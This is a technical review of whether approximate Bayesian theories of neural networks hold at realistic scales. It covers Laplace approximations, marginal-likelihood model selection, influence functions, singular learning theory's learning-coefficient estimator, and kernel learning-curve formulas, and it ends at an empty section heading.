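Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from a posterior by simulating a particle that slides over the surface V. Given unlimited time, its samples follow the true posterior, so it can serve as a reference. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a version of ResNet-20 with 40,960 CIFAR images. The CIFAR-10 run used 512 specialized processors and as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data to produce 720 usable samples.

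The posterior they found doesn't look like one Gaussian. In a plane through three samples from a single run, the samples appeared to sit on separate peaks within a region of complicated shape. They also argue, with supporting measurements, that in large networks the prior tends to set the overall scale of the posterior. This would weaken the case for the Laplace approximation, which relies on the data having shrunk the posterior to a point. Their baselines were ensembles, other approximate samplers, and variational inference, which fits a Gaussian by optimization. Laplace was not among them, so the study tests the shape that Laplace assumes more directly than the quality of its predictions.

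The HMC reference may not be perfect either. A standard diagnostic indicated that separate runs agreed on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10, but some individual weights had clearly not converged. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalyzed the samples and found that the accuracy of different runs differed by up to 8% on some kinds of corrupted image. This makes HMC an unreliable standard for judging small differences between methods. But it does little to support the single Gaussian, because runs that are still exploring would find more structure if they ran longer.

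A nearly exact posterior did not always give the best predictions. HMC did better than ordinary training and large ensembles on clean test images, but worse than a single conventionally trained network on heavily corrupted ones.

### Choosing between networks by marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood is harder to approximate than predictions because it depends on the total volume of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues tested whether researchers could use the Laplace estimate to choose the better of several architectures, a use that had recently become popular. They ranked 25 convolutional and residual networks by the estimate and by test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

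With a prior precision of 100, the two rankings agreed to some extent. Lowering the precision to 0.1 and then 0.001 made the correlation between them increasingly negative but hardly changed test accuracy. Anyone using the weaker priors to select architectures would have tended to choose the worse ones.

The penalty term accounts for this. Lowering λ from 100 to 0.001 adds ½ ln 100,000, or about 5.8, to the penalty for each direction that the data determine well. If one network has 10,000 more such directions than another, its log marginal likelihood falls by about 58,000 relative to the other's, regardless of its accuracy.

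The Laplace approximation causes only part of the trouble, because even an exact marginal likelihood can favor the worse model. Lotfi and colleagues also fitted sums of sines and cosines to 100 noisy points. These models are linear in their parameters, so their marginal likelihoods have an exact formula. The true curve had nine frequencies, and a nine-frequency model fitted it much better than a three-frequency one. But the log marginal likelihood was only 28.9 for the nine-frequency model, compared with 53.8 for the three-frequency model.

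The marginal likelihood measures how well a model predicts each data point from the ones before it, starting with no data. A flexible model with a vague prior predicts the first few points so badly that its later success may not make up for it. The ranking finally reversed with 297 points. An exact calculation for neural networks could fail in the same way, so a better approximation to the marginal likelihood wouldn't necessarily improve model selection.

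Dropping the early points from the score gives the conditional marginal likelihood, which correlated positively with accuracy for both strong and weak priors. The very largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were overconfident. Tuning the prior precision also helped, but with one shared precision the correlation was still negative among the convolutional networks alone and became positive only when the residual networks were included.

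### Can it be useful without being accurate?

Practitioners can reasonably set much of this aside, because they want sensible error bars on predictions and don't care whether a Gaussian resembles a posterior over 270,000 weights. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) takes this view, calling the approximation a pragmatic local estimate and judging it by the spread of the network's outputs. Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, go further and skip the posterior over parameters. They add the model's own prediction to the training data, refit, and use the resulting change in fit and curvature to approximate the predictive distribution. This gave better calibration than classical Laplace across a range of regression tasks.

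The reply depends on tuning. Bergamin and colleagues say that adjusting the prior precision after training plays a crucial role in Laplace's performance, although it has no theoretical justification. In the two-weight network, raising λ from 1 to 100 in the covariance, without retraining, cuts the average error in uv from 0.25 to about 0.005. The predictions are then fine, but the Gaussian covers only a short stretch of the curve along which the posterior lies, so it describes the remaining uncertainty about u and v less well than before. The damping in the table above has much the same effect on a real network.

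Tuned Laplace is best understood as a calibration method with a well-chosen shape and an adjustable width. It can be very useful, and linearized Laplace keeps the trained network's prediction as its mean, so adding error bars doesn't reduce accuracy. But the evidence for the error bars is their performance on validation data, so it extends only to similar inputs. Tuning one number can correct the average width without correcting the relative widths for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The large-n theorem can't justify the error bars on other inputs, because tuning was needed where the theorem's conditions failed.

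### Removing one training example

Influence functions apply the same quadratic expansion to a different question, namely how a trained model would change if one example had been missing from its training data. Removing example i subtracts its loss ℓᵢ from V, which leaves a slope of −∇ℓᵢ at the old minimum. One step to the bottom of the parabola moves the parameters by

Δw ≈ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(ŵ).

Influence functions are attractive because they require no retraining. In linear regression, where the exact effect of removing an example has a formula, the estimated change in the prediction for that example is 1 − aᵢ times the true change. Here aᵢ, the example's leverage, measures how strongly the fit depends on it. The average leverage is p/n, where p is the effective dimension from above. So influence functions are accurate for typical examples when p is much smaller than n, which is a far weaker condition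 than d² ≪ n. But they can be badly wrong for the unusual examples that people most want to find.

Tests of influence functions on neural networks gave mixed results. Koh and Liang, who popularized the method in deep learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), found that its estimates agreed closely with actual retraining for logistic regression and correlated well with it for a small convolutional network. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

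Bae, Ng and colleagues explained why influence functions can fail to predict the effect of retraining without an example in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). Retraining a network from scratch can take it to a different minimum, which no expansion around the old one could predict. They found that influence functions instead closely track how the trained network changes when its fit to one example is removed while a penalty keeps its parameters and other predictions near their current values. Influence functions are therefore a reasonable way to look for mislabelled or influential data, but they don't show what the network would have learned without the example.

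## Does singular learning theory's large-sample formula hold at real sample sizes?

A neural network's loss is usually flat in some directions, which can make the Laplace approximation wrong however much data there is. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces it with a formula that becomes correct as the number of samples n goes to infinity. The formula depends on a number called the local learning coefficient (LLC). Researchers have estimated the LLC accurately in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, but those networks are unusually simple. When a loss is only nearly flat, the formula may become accurate only when n is far larger than any real dataset, and an LLC estimate made at ordinary n then measures something other than the limiting coefficient.

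### From curvature to volume

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. In the Laplace formula it includes the term ½ ln det H, where H is the Hessian of the loss. A single exactly flat direction makes det H zero and sends this term to minus infinity. Including the prior in H makes the term finite, but the Gaussian approximation to the posterior can still have the wrong shape, as it did for the two-weight network.

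Watanabe's theory uses volume instead of curvature. Let w* be a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. For the one-parameter loss w², these are the settings with |w| below √ε, so V shrinks as ε^(1/2). For w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, V shrinks only as ε^(1/4). In general, for small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(q−1).

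The exponent λ now denotes the LLC instead of the prior precision, and q is a whole number called the multiplicity. A lower λ means more parameter settings are nearly as good as the best one.

The free energy follows from the volume. Almost all of the integral of e^(−nL) comes from settings whose excess loss is below about 1/n, so the integral is roughly e^(−nL(w*)) × V(1/n). Taking minus the logarithm gives

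F = nL(w*) + λ ln n − (q − 1) ln ln n + a bounded remainder.

If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, λ is d/2 and the formula's first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller. For example, a linear network with two 100 × 100 weight matrices has 20,000 parameters, so d/2 is 10,000. If the matrix it has to learn has rank 10, the smallest λ among its perfect solutions is 3,987.5.

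The corrections shrink very slowly relative to ln n, because ln n itself grows slowly and is only 13.8 at a million samples. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, uv, and the correct output is 0. Then λ = ½ and q = 2. At n = 1 million, λ ln n is 6.9 and the ln ln n term is −2.6, which is 38% as large in magnitude.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate λ by sampling instead. Suppose we draw parameter settings near w* with probability proportional to e^(−tL). If V is proportional to ε^λ, the excess loss of these samples follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/t, so multiplying the average excess loss by t gives λ. The estimator uses t = n/ln n:

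λ̂ = (n/ln n) × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

This is equivalent to sampling from a posterior with the log-likelihood divided by ln n or, in physics terms, sampling at an inverse temperature of 1/ln n. Watanabe had shown that at this temperature the average of nL has the same leading terms as the free energy.

Lau and colleagues keep the samples near w* by multiplying the density by the Gaussian e^(−g|w − w*|²/2). They conjecture, but don't prove, that this leaves the coefficient unchanged for suitable g.

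They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step uses a small batch of data to estimate the gradient and moves the parameters by

Δw = −(δ/2) [t∇L(w) + g(w − w*)] + √δ × Gaussian noise.

If the step size δ is too small, the samples don't spread far enough and λ̂ comes out too low. If it is too large, the sampler becomes unstable and λ̂ comes out too high or the run fails.

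For a quadratic loss, we can calculate the estimate a perfect sampler would give. A direction with curvature h contributes ½ × th/(th + g), which is almost ½ if h is well above g/t and almost 0 if h is well below it. The estimate is therefore half an effective dimension, much like the one in Spokoiny's Laplace bounds. This dimension is roughly the number of directions with curvature above g/t, a threshold that falls as n grows.

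An estimate can therefore mislead in several ways. The sampler may not have reached its target distribution. Even with a perfect sampler, λ̂ may differ from the limiting λ because V(ε) isn't yet a pure power of ε at the tolerance being explored. The exact λ also gives a poor free energy estimate if the bounded remainder is large.

### Deep linear networks

Deep linear networks provide the best test of the estimator because Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula for their learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues randomly generated about 550 such networks, with roughly 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and used 100,000 or a million synthetic samples for each. The estimates closely matched the theoretical values at all sizes. The largest networks had about 100 times as many parameters as samples, so the estimator can be accurate even with fewer samples than parameters.

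Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out a weakness in this comparison. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among perfect solutions, which is only a lower bound on the coefficient of a solution chosen at random. They built a benchmark in which each solution's coefficient is known, and used it to compare SGLD with four other samplers. Two of these adapt the step size to each parameter, as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do, and the other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, add momentum.

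| Sampler | Most degenerate solutions, small networks | Less degenerate solutions, small networks | Most degenerate solutions, 1 to 100 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low | Accurate | Accurate only at step sizes where many runs diverge |
| SGLD with RMSProp | Slightly too high | Consistently too high | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes |
| SGLD with Adam | Slightly too high | Consistently too high | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes |
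| SGHMC and SGNHT | Fairly accurate | Accurate, with less scatter | More sensitive to step size than the adaptive samplers |

The small networks had up to about 10,000 parameters. For larger networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland could calculate exact coefficients only for the most degenerate solutions. The adaptive samplers were also better at ranking large networks by their coefficients. On a small transformer, where the true values are unknown, SGLD sometimes gave plausible but inaccurate estimates without obvious warning. The RMSProp version failed obviously when its step size was too large, which makes it easier to tune.

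These experiments mainly test the sampler. They also show that λ̂ can be close to the limiting λ at a million samples, but the benchmark networks make this easy. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's construction, every singular value of the target matrix (the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions) is either exactly zero or between about 0.37 and 2.7, so no direction is almost but not exactly flat. Hitchcock and Hoogland also warn that deep linear networks don't exhibit every kind of degeneracy. Neither study compared the free-energy formula with an exact free energy.

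### Toy tests of the free-energy account

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests whether free energy can predict when networks change their behavior. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked, meaning that their test accuracy jumped suddenly long after they had fitted the training data. The hypothesis, based on the theory of chemical reaction rates, was that the logarithm of the waiting time before a transition depends linearly on the change in free energy. The fitted slope had the predicted sign, but the relationship was weak. In a second experiment, on tiny networks that pass through several transitions, even the sign of the slope depended on how the transitions were detected.

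The result is weak evidence for or against singular learning theory. Lakkapragada appears to have calculated the free energy from nL + λ̂ ln n, so the test assumed the formula. The hypothesis also needs an extra assumption, because reaction rates depend on the height of the barrier between two states as well as on the difference between them.

Some of Lakkapragada's other experiments do compare λ̂ with known learning coefficients. For a product of two matrices, of sizes 100 × r and r × 100, the theoretical coefficient is 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates was 87.3r − 0.43r², so both terms were 13–14% too small. The discrepancy could be due to sampler error or a finite-n effect, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

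For polynomials, the estimates were far below the theoretical value of about half the degree, and they were lowest when the inputs came from a narrow interval. The likely reason is that many coefficients barely affect the loss. With inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 changes the output by at most one millionth, which is too little to detect with 500 samples. With unlimited data every coefficient would count, but at n = 500 the estimator correctly excludes most of them. Lakkapragada instead suggests that restricting the inputs lets different polynomials represent the same function, but two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical.

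### A nearly flat direction

The same thing happens in a model with one parameter and the loss

L(w) = 0.001w² + w⁴.

The curvature at the minimum is positive, so the true LLC is ½. But the w⁴ term is larger than the quadratic term until |w| falls to about 0.03, at which point each term is one millionth. The estimator samples weights with excess losses of about (ln n)/n, so the quadratic term doesn't dominate at those weights until n/ln n reaches about a million, or n reaches about 17 million.

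The table gives the value of λ̂ from a perfect sampler, with a flat prior and no noise in the data.

| Samples n | λ̂ |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.27 |
| 1 million | 0.29 |
| 17 million | 0.37 |
| 100 million | 0.43 |
| 1 billion | 0.49 |
| Limit | 0.50 |

With 100,000 samples, the estimator gives 0.27, which is close to the learning coefficient of a different loss, w⁴. A better sampler would not change this, and 0.27 is arguably more useful than the true coefficient because it describes how the volume behaves at the scale the data can resolve. If the coefficient on the quadratic term were one millionth instead of one thousandth, the estimate would shift from the w⁴ value toward the true one at about 31 trillion samples.

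The free energy itself converges much more slowly. Suppose the prior has density 1 near the minimum. At n = 100,000 the exact free energy is 2.4, while the limiting formula's leading term, ½ ln n, is 5.8. The difference is mostly the bounded remainder, which tends to −4.0 in this example. Because this remainder doesn't shrink, ½ ln n comes within 10% of the exact value only when n reaches about 3 × 10³⁸. In a model with a million independent directions like this one, the error at n = 100,000 would be about 3.4 million.

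Constants like this cancel in some calculations. The expected error on the next sample, beyond the unavoidable part, depends on how much the free energy rises when n increases by one. For large n, this excess error is approximately λ/n. A theory can therefore predict generalization well while getting the total free energy badly wrong. But comparing two solutions is reliable only if their remainders are similar.

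### Vaintrob's objections

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (Vaintrob, 2025) accepts that singular learning theory is correct as the sample size n goes to infinity with the network fixed, but argues that realistic networks are nowhere near that limit. In earlier work, Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery found that the local learning coefficient (LLC) estimator tracked the difference between networks that had memorized modular addition and networks that had learned a general method.

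Part of the argument is that exact singularities are fragile. If a network only approximates its target function, for example by building a polynomial out of sigmoid curves, a direction that would have been exactly flat becomes slightly curved. With enough data, the coefficient then approaches the value for an ordinary curved minimum, unless an exact symmetry of the architecture keeps a direction flat. The low values that researchers measure would come from nearly flat directions, as in the one-parameter example.

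The other part of the objection is that networks have so many parameters that small errors in each direction can add up to an enormous total error. Vaintrob says that a mathematical guarantee could require a number of samples exponential in some power of the parameter count, but concedes that such worst-case results are often far too pessimistic in practice. The objection therefore needs supporting examples.

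For modular addition, Vaintrob uses a mean-field analysis in which each neuron's weights behave, to a first approximation, like an independent draw from the same distribution. The leading free energy is then the number of neurons times an integral over that distribution, and is not determined by any single basin around a singularity. The resulting coefficient need not be rational, whereas a true local learning coefficient (LLC) must be. In an idealized version, this mean-field description holds until the sample size n is exponential in the number of neurons.

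In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) use a theory in which the kernel adapts to the data, and derive predictions for networks learning a cubic polynomial and modular addition. They find that a network after grokking resembles a physical system in the mixed phase that follows a first-order transition, such as partly frozen water. Its internal representations differ sharply from those before the transition. This supports the claim that an expansion based on many neurons can describe grokking. Vaintrob makes the further claim that this expansion contradicts the singular formula at these sample sizes, which would be easier to assess by directly comparing the two predicted free energies at several values of n.

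Vaintrob's second example is the factorization of a weight matrix into two narrower ones, as in LoRA, a common method for fine-tuning language models. The singular formula is accurate if some of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one. In trained networks, however, most singular values roughly follow a power law i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5.

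Such a spectrum has no natural cutoff below which singular values can be treated as zero. With α = 0.5, three times as many singular values lie between half the cutoff and the cutoff as lie above it, wherever the cutoff is. Vaintrob reports that setting the small values to zero gives the wrong free energy at every n, and even the wrong power law. The mechanism is plausible, and the deep-linear benchmarks don't test it, but Vaintrob doesn't give the derivation. The example also holds the rest of the network fixed, so it may not represent training as a whole.

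### Learning to output zero

A follow-up by Vaintrob, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, gives a more concrete example, with 128 hidden neurons, one input x and 256 parameters:

y = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x).

The correct output is always zero. The network can represent it exactly, so there is no approximation error. Setting every a to zero works for any values of the b's.

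Vaintrob writes the output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are independent components of the function when the inputs are normally distributed. The squared size of the kth component falls roughly as e^(−π√k), and only odd k appear. The kth component has no noticeable effect on the loss until the sample size n exceeds about e^(π√k). So only about (ln n)²/(2π²) components noticeably affect the loss, and λ̂ can be at most about half that number.

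This limits λ̂ to about 5 at a million samples and 19 at a trillion. Vaintrob took the true LLC to be 64. Because λ̂ could not reach that value until n was about 7 × 10²¹, Vaintrob concluded that the singular limit was irrelevant at any realistic scale. A sampling experiment agreed with the prediction that λ̂ grows in proportion to (ln n)², although Vaintrob notes that sampling at such low temperatures is unreliable.

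But the true coefficient isn't 64. A commenter pointed out the error, as did Watanabe by email, and Vaintrob conceded it. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, gives the formula for a network of width m with one input and one output. If s is √m rounded down to a whole number,

λ = (m + s² + s)/(4s + 2).

For m = 128 this is about 5.65. By Vaintrob's rule, λ̂ could reach its limit at about 3 million samples instead of 7 × 10²¹. This estimate is rough because it ignores constant factors and assumes the b's are at most 1. It is also a minimum, since λ̂ could stay below the upper limit for longer. Still, the example no longer shows that a 256-parameter network needs an astronomical amount of data.

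Vaintrob replied that the basic problem remains, which seems right for wider networks. The true coefficient grows as √m/2, while the upper limit on λ̂ grows only as (ln n)². At width 10,000 the coefficient is 50, and the same rule requires at least 2 × 10¹⁹ samples. However, this conclusion depends on the activation function. The commenter noted that the coefficient of a two-layer linear network doesn't increase with width, so the problem doesn't arise there.

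Watanabe's paper covers the same task but is not presented as a reply. Watanabe argues that singularities still matter in wide networks, because training the hidden weights gives a lower generalization error than fixing them at random values, even though it adds trainable parameters. In the large-sample limit, a network with fixed hidden weights, m trained output weights and n samples has an error of m/(2n). At width 128 this is 64/n, compared with 5.65/n when all the weights are trained. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, the error is 500,000/n with fixed hidden weights and at most about 13,700/n with all the weights trained.

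This is good evidence against the idea that infinite width makes singularities irrelevant. But Watanabe assumes that n is much larger than the width, and doesn't calculate how much larger. The derivation for fixed hidden weights contains a correction that disappears only when n exceeds the inverse of every eigenvalue of a matrix of overlaps between neurons. With 128 smooth functions of a single input, most of those eigenvalues are very small. At ordinary n, the network with fixed hidden weights would therefore have an error well below 64/n, and its disadvantage would be smaller than the limiting formulas suggest.

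### Is a finite-scale measurement enough?

Defenders of singular learning theory can reply that every use of an asymptotic expansion at finite n carries the same risk, and that experiments are needed to show when the expansion is good enough. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the LLC estimator, had described one such use before Vaintrob's objections appeared. If one solution has a lower loss than another but a higher LLC, the posterior should jump from the simpler solution to the more accurate one at some critical n. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues had tested this in a toy model, and Murfet suggested comparing estimated LLCs to look for evidence of it in larger networks.

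Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 lower than another's but a learning coefficient 10 higher. Ignoring the bounded remainders, the jump to the more accurate solution comes at n/ln n = 10,000, or about 117,000 samples. If the remainder is larger by 50 for the more accurate solution, the jump comes at about 170,000 samples. That difference in remainders would be tiny for a network with millions of parameters. So one can correctly predict a transition from the coefficients and still poorly estimate the sample size at which it happens.

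A more modest defence is that λ̂ is useful even if it doesn't equal the limiting coefficient. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calibrate their estimates for ResNet-18, an image classifier, because nobody knows its true LLC. They instead compare networks that differ in only one training setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even when the training losses were nearly identical. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that many applications depend only on how the coefficient changes during training or which of two coefficients is larger. Two members of the Lau team work at Timaeus, a research group that uses such measurements to study how structure develops inside networks.

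Vaintrob largely agrees with this defence, accepting λ̂ in the second post as a well-founded measure of effective complexity at a finite scale and praising several of Timaeus's experiments in the first. The disagreement is over whether singularities explain the results. Vaintrob would use terms from physics, such as heat capacity, that don't imply any particular geometry. Another commenter pointed to a paper by Chen and Murfet on how λ̂ depends on which components of the data a model can resolve. Vaintrob found it interesting but replied that it still analyzes the geometry of a loss landscape, with some components removed, and doesn't supply the missing many-particle theory.

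On the evidence so far, the estimator has passed serious tests, but the asymptotic explanation has not been seriously tested on a realistic nonlinear network. Vaintrob has shown how the large-sample limit could be irrelevant, but the most fully worked example contained a large error, and the low-rank result has no published derivation.

If λ̂ is treated as a finite-scale measurement, it could also differ between two equivalent descriptions of the same network. The true LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters that preserves the loss, which is one of its main advantages over measures based on curvature. Lau and colleagues emphasize that this holds only because the LLC is a limit. The volume V(ε) at a fixed ε is not guaranteed to stay the same under such a change.

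Repeating the estimate at several temperatures can show that λ̂ is still changing, but λ̂ can also look stable before it reaches its limit. In the one-parameter example, λ̂ rises only from 0.25 to 0.27 as n increases from 1,000 to 100,000, then doubles at larger n.

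## Do theories that scale data and parameters together predict real learning curves?

The Laplace approximation and singular learning theory both keep the network fixed while the number of samples n goes to infinity. In a proportional limit, n and the size of the model grow together at a constant ratio. Theories based on this limit very accurately predict learning curves (test error plotted against n) for kernel regression on images. They also predict them well for small Bayesian networks, but those tests used at most about a thousand training samples, and the predictions had already started to fail for the deeper networks.

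### Why the ratio matters

Suppose we fit a linear model with d parameters to n samples with independent Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance σ². If d is fixed and n grows, the noise adds σ²d/n to the test error, to leading order. At n = 2d this gives σ²/2, but the correct value is almost exactly σ²d/(n − d) = σ², twice as large. Increasing n and d in proportion does not reduce this discrepancy.

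The formula goes wrong because it assumes the covariance of the sampled inputs has converged to the true covariance, whose eigenvalues here are all 1. With n = 2d, the sample covariance's eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9 however large the problem is, and the fit amplifies noise in the directions where those eigenvalues are small.

Modern networks are rarely in the limit where the number of parameters d stays fixed while the amount of training data n grows to infinity. ResNet-20 has about five parameters for every CIFAR-10 training image, and d/n often stays roughly constant as language models grow.

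### The formula for kernel regression

Kernel regression uses the same prediction formula as a fully trained lazy network, but with any kernel K, not just the NTK. It can also add a constant δ, called the ridge, to the diagonal of the n × n kernel matrix to discourage overfitting. The kernel has eigenfunctions φᵢ(x), or modes, with eigenvalues λᵢ, which means that averaging K(x, x′)φᵢ(x′) over random inputs x′ gives λᵢφᵢ(x). The target function is a sum of these modes with weights vᵢ.

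To predict the test error, first find the threshold κ that solves

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n.

The fraction rᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) is the learnability of mode i. It is close to 1 if λᵢ is well above κ and close to 0 if λᵢ is well below it. The model's weight on mode i, averaged over training sets, is rᵢvᵢ. Without a ridge, the learnabilities of all the modes add up to n, the number of training samples.

The predicted test error, including the label noise σ², is

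n/(n − Σ rᵢ²) × [Σ (1 − rᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ²].

The bracket contains the error of the average prediction plus the noise. The factor in front accounts for variation between training sets.

For example, take d = 2,000 modes that all have eigenvalue 1, with n = 1,000 samples, no noise and no ridge:

- The threshold equation is 2,000/(1 + κ) = 1,000, so κ = 1 and every mode has learnability ½.
- The average prediction has half the correct weight on each mode, which leaves (½)² = ¼ of the target's variance as error.
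- Σ rᵢ² is 2,000 × ¼ = 500, so the factor in front is 1,000/(1,000 − 500) = 2.
- The test error is 2 × ¼, or half the target's variance.

A geometric argument gives the same answer. For a linear model with Gaussian inputs, regression without a ridge recovers the part of the true weight vector that lies in the space spanned by the training inputs. A random 1,000-dimensional subspace of a 2,000-dimensional space captures half of a vector's squared length on average, so the formula is exact in this case. A single training set typically gives an error within about 0.016 of this average.

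The results in the table are for labels with added noise, whose variance is a tenth of the target's. Errors are given as fractions of the target's variance and exclude this noise.

| Samples n | No noise | Noise, no ridge | Noise, best ridge | Fixed-d leading term for the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 1,900 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
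| 200,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Without a ridge penalty, going from 1,000 to 1,900 noisy samples more than triples the error, because the model then has barely enough parameters to fit the noise exactly and can do so only with very large weights. Researchers call the resulting peak double descent. The fixed-d term does not predict this peak, although it is accurate at 100 samples per parameter.

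### Tests on images

The early tests are now mostly of historical interest. In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) derived the formula with a method from statistical physics and compared it with kernel regression on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They calculated the eigenvalues and target weights from the dataset, so only the learning curve was a prediction. The predicted curve closely matched the average error over many random training sets, even with a few samples. The formula also explained why a kernel needs fewer examples to tell 0s from 1s than 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues are similar for the two tasks, but more of the 0-versus-1 target lies in the modes with the largest eigenvalues.

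Canatar and colleagues also trained a real network, with one hidden layer of 50,000 neurons, on an artificial linear target. Its error followed the formula up to a certain n, beyond which finite-width effects made it deviate.

*More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) used kernels from residual networks with 18 to 101 layers, most of them pretrained on ImageNet. It estimated test error without using the unknown target weights. The theory implies that training error equals test error times (δ/(nκ))², and δ/(nκ) can be estimated from the kernel matrix. In the noiseless example above, a ridge of δ = 300 gives κ = 1.5 and a training error of 0.021. Dividing this training error by (300/1,500)² = 0.04 gives the correct test error, 0.53.

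Over 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the measured error, in both absolute and relative terms. For each dataset, the correlation between predicted and measured errors was at least 0.979. An estimate based on the size of the fitted weights had a negative correlation with measured error, and the correlations for one based only on eigenvalues ranged from 0.08 to 0.98. The target weights mattered a great deal. Training on ImageNet made the eigenvalues decay more slowly, which by itself would increase the error, but it also concentrated the target in the leading modes, which reduced the error by more.

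However, this test is much easier because the kernel was measured after training, so the theory only has to predict a regression on features the network has already learned. That regression was also less accurate than fine-tuning the whole network. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, it misclassified 21.3% of test images, compared with 15.3% for fine-tuning, and the formula does not predict this difference.

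*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) also predicted the kernel's modes and eigenvalues. It treated images as Gaussian, with the covariance measured from the data. Each mode is then approximately a product of Hermite polynomials in the principal components, which are the uncorrelated directions in which the images vary. Its eigenvalue is the product of the components' variances, times a constant that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree. For example, if two components have variances of 0.2 and 0.1, the mode that multiplies the two components has an eigenvalue of 0.02 times the constant for degree two.

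The resulting curves closely matched kernel regression on real labels, such as vehicles versus animals in CIFAR-5m. For artificial targets on ImageNet images, the theory also predicted how many samples the kernel needed to reach a given error, including the constant factor. The theory still needed target weights measured from 80,000 labeled images, so it isn't a method for forecasting a large training run from a small one.

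Karkada and colleagues also trained three-layer networks in the feature-learning regime on individual Hermite polynomials. The kernel theory's eigenvalues correctly predicted the order in which the networks learned the polynomials, but the theory exaggerated the differences in training time. Training time grew as 1/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue, instead of the 1/λ expected for a fixed kernel. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took only about 10 times as long to learn.

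*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) applies a similar theory to in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters. Learning curves calculated entirely from theory agreed very well with those from kernel regression. The experimenters didn't have enough computer memory to measure the target weights cleanly, so they used the learning curve to check them indirectly. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, because different weights can produce similar curves.

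### When features behave like Gaussian ones

The formula depends on the inputs only through the eigenvalues and target weights. Its derivation treats the values of the modes on a random input as independent Gaussian variables. This can't be exactly true, since one mode is often a function of another, as z² − 1 is of z. Gaussian universality is the hypothesis that the learning curve is still the same as if the values were independent Gaussians.

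The Gaussian formula can be too optimistic because it assumes that every sample carries a little information about every feature. Suppose instead that each input activates exactly one of 2,000 features, chosen at random, as when a model looks up a word in a vocabulary. With suitable scaling, every eigenvalue is 1, so the formula again predicts an error of 0.50 after 1,000 noiseless samples. But the model learns only the features that appear in the training data, and 61% of them don't, so the true error is 0.61. After 4,000 samples, the true error is still 0.14, while the formula predicts zero.

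Image kernels are much closer to the Gaussian case. Karkada and colleagues note that the formula's formal conditions don't hold for any realistic kernel regression, yet its error is usually small even at modest n. Their additional assumption that the inputs are Gaussian is less reliable. It worked well for CIFAR-10, less well for street-view digits, worse for MNIST and worst for a table of mushroom characteristics. For less smooth kernels, including the ReLU NTK, accurate predictions also required data that varied in many directions. For one of these kernels, the predictions on real labels failed unless every image was first rescaled to the same norm.

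Theorists have identified other failures, some of which depend on how the sizes scale. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) studies a failure for random features under quadratic scaling, and *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) analyzes the breakdown for models trained by minimizing a loss. Good results on photographs therefore don't show that the formula works for text, where many words are rare.

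### Bayesian networks of finite width

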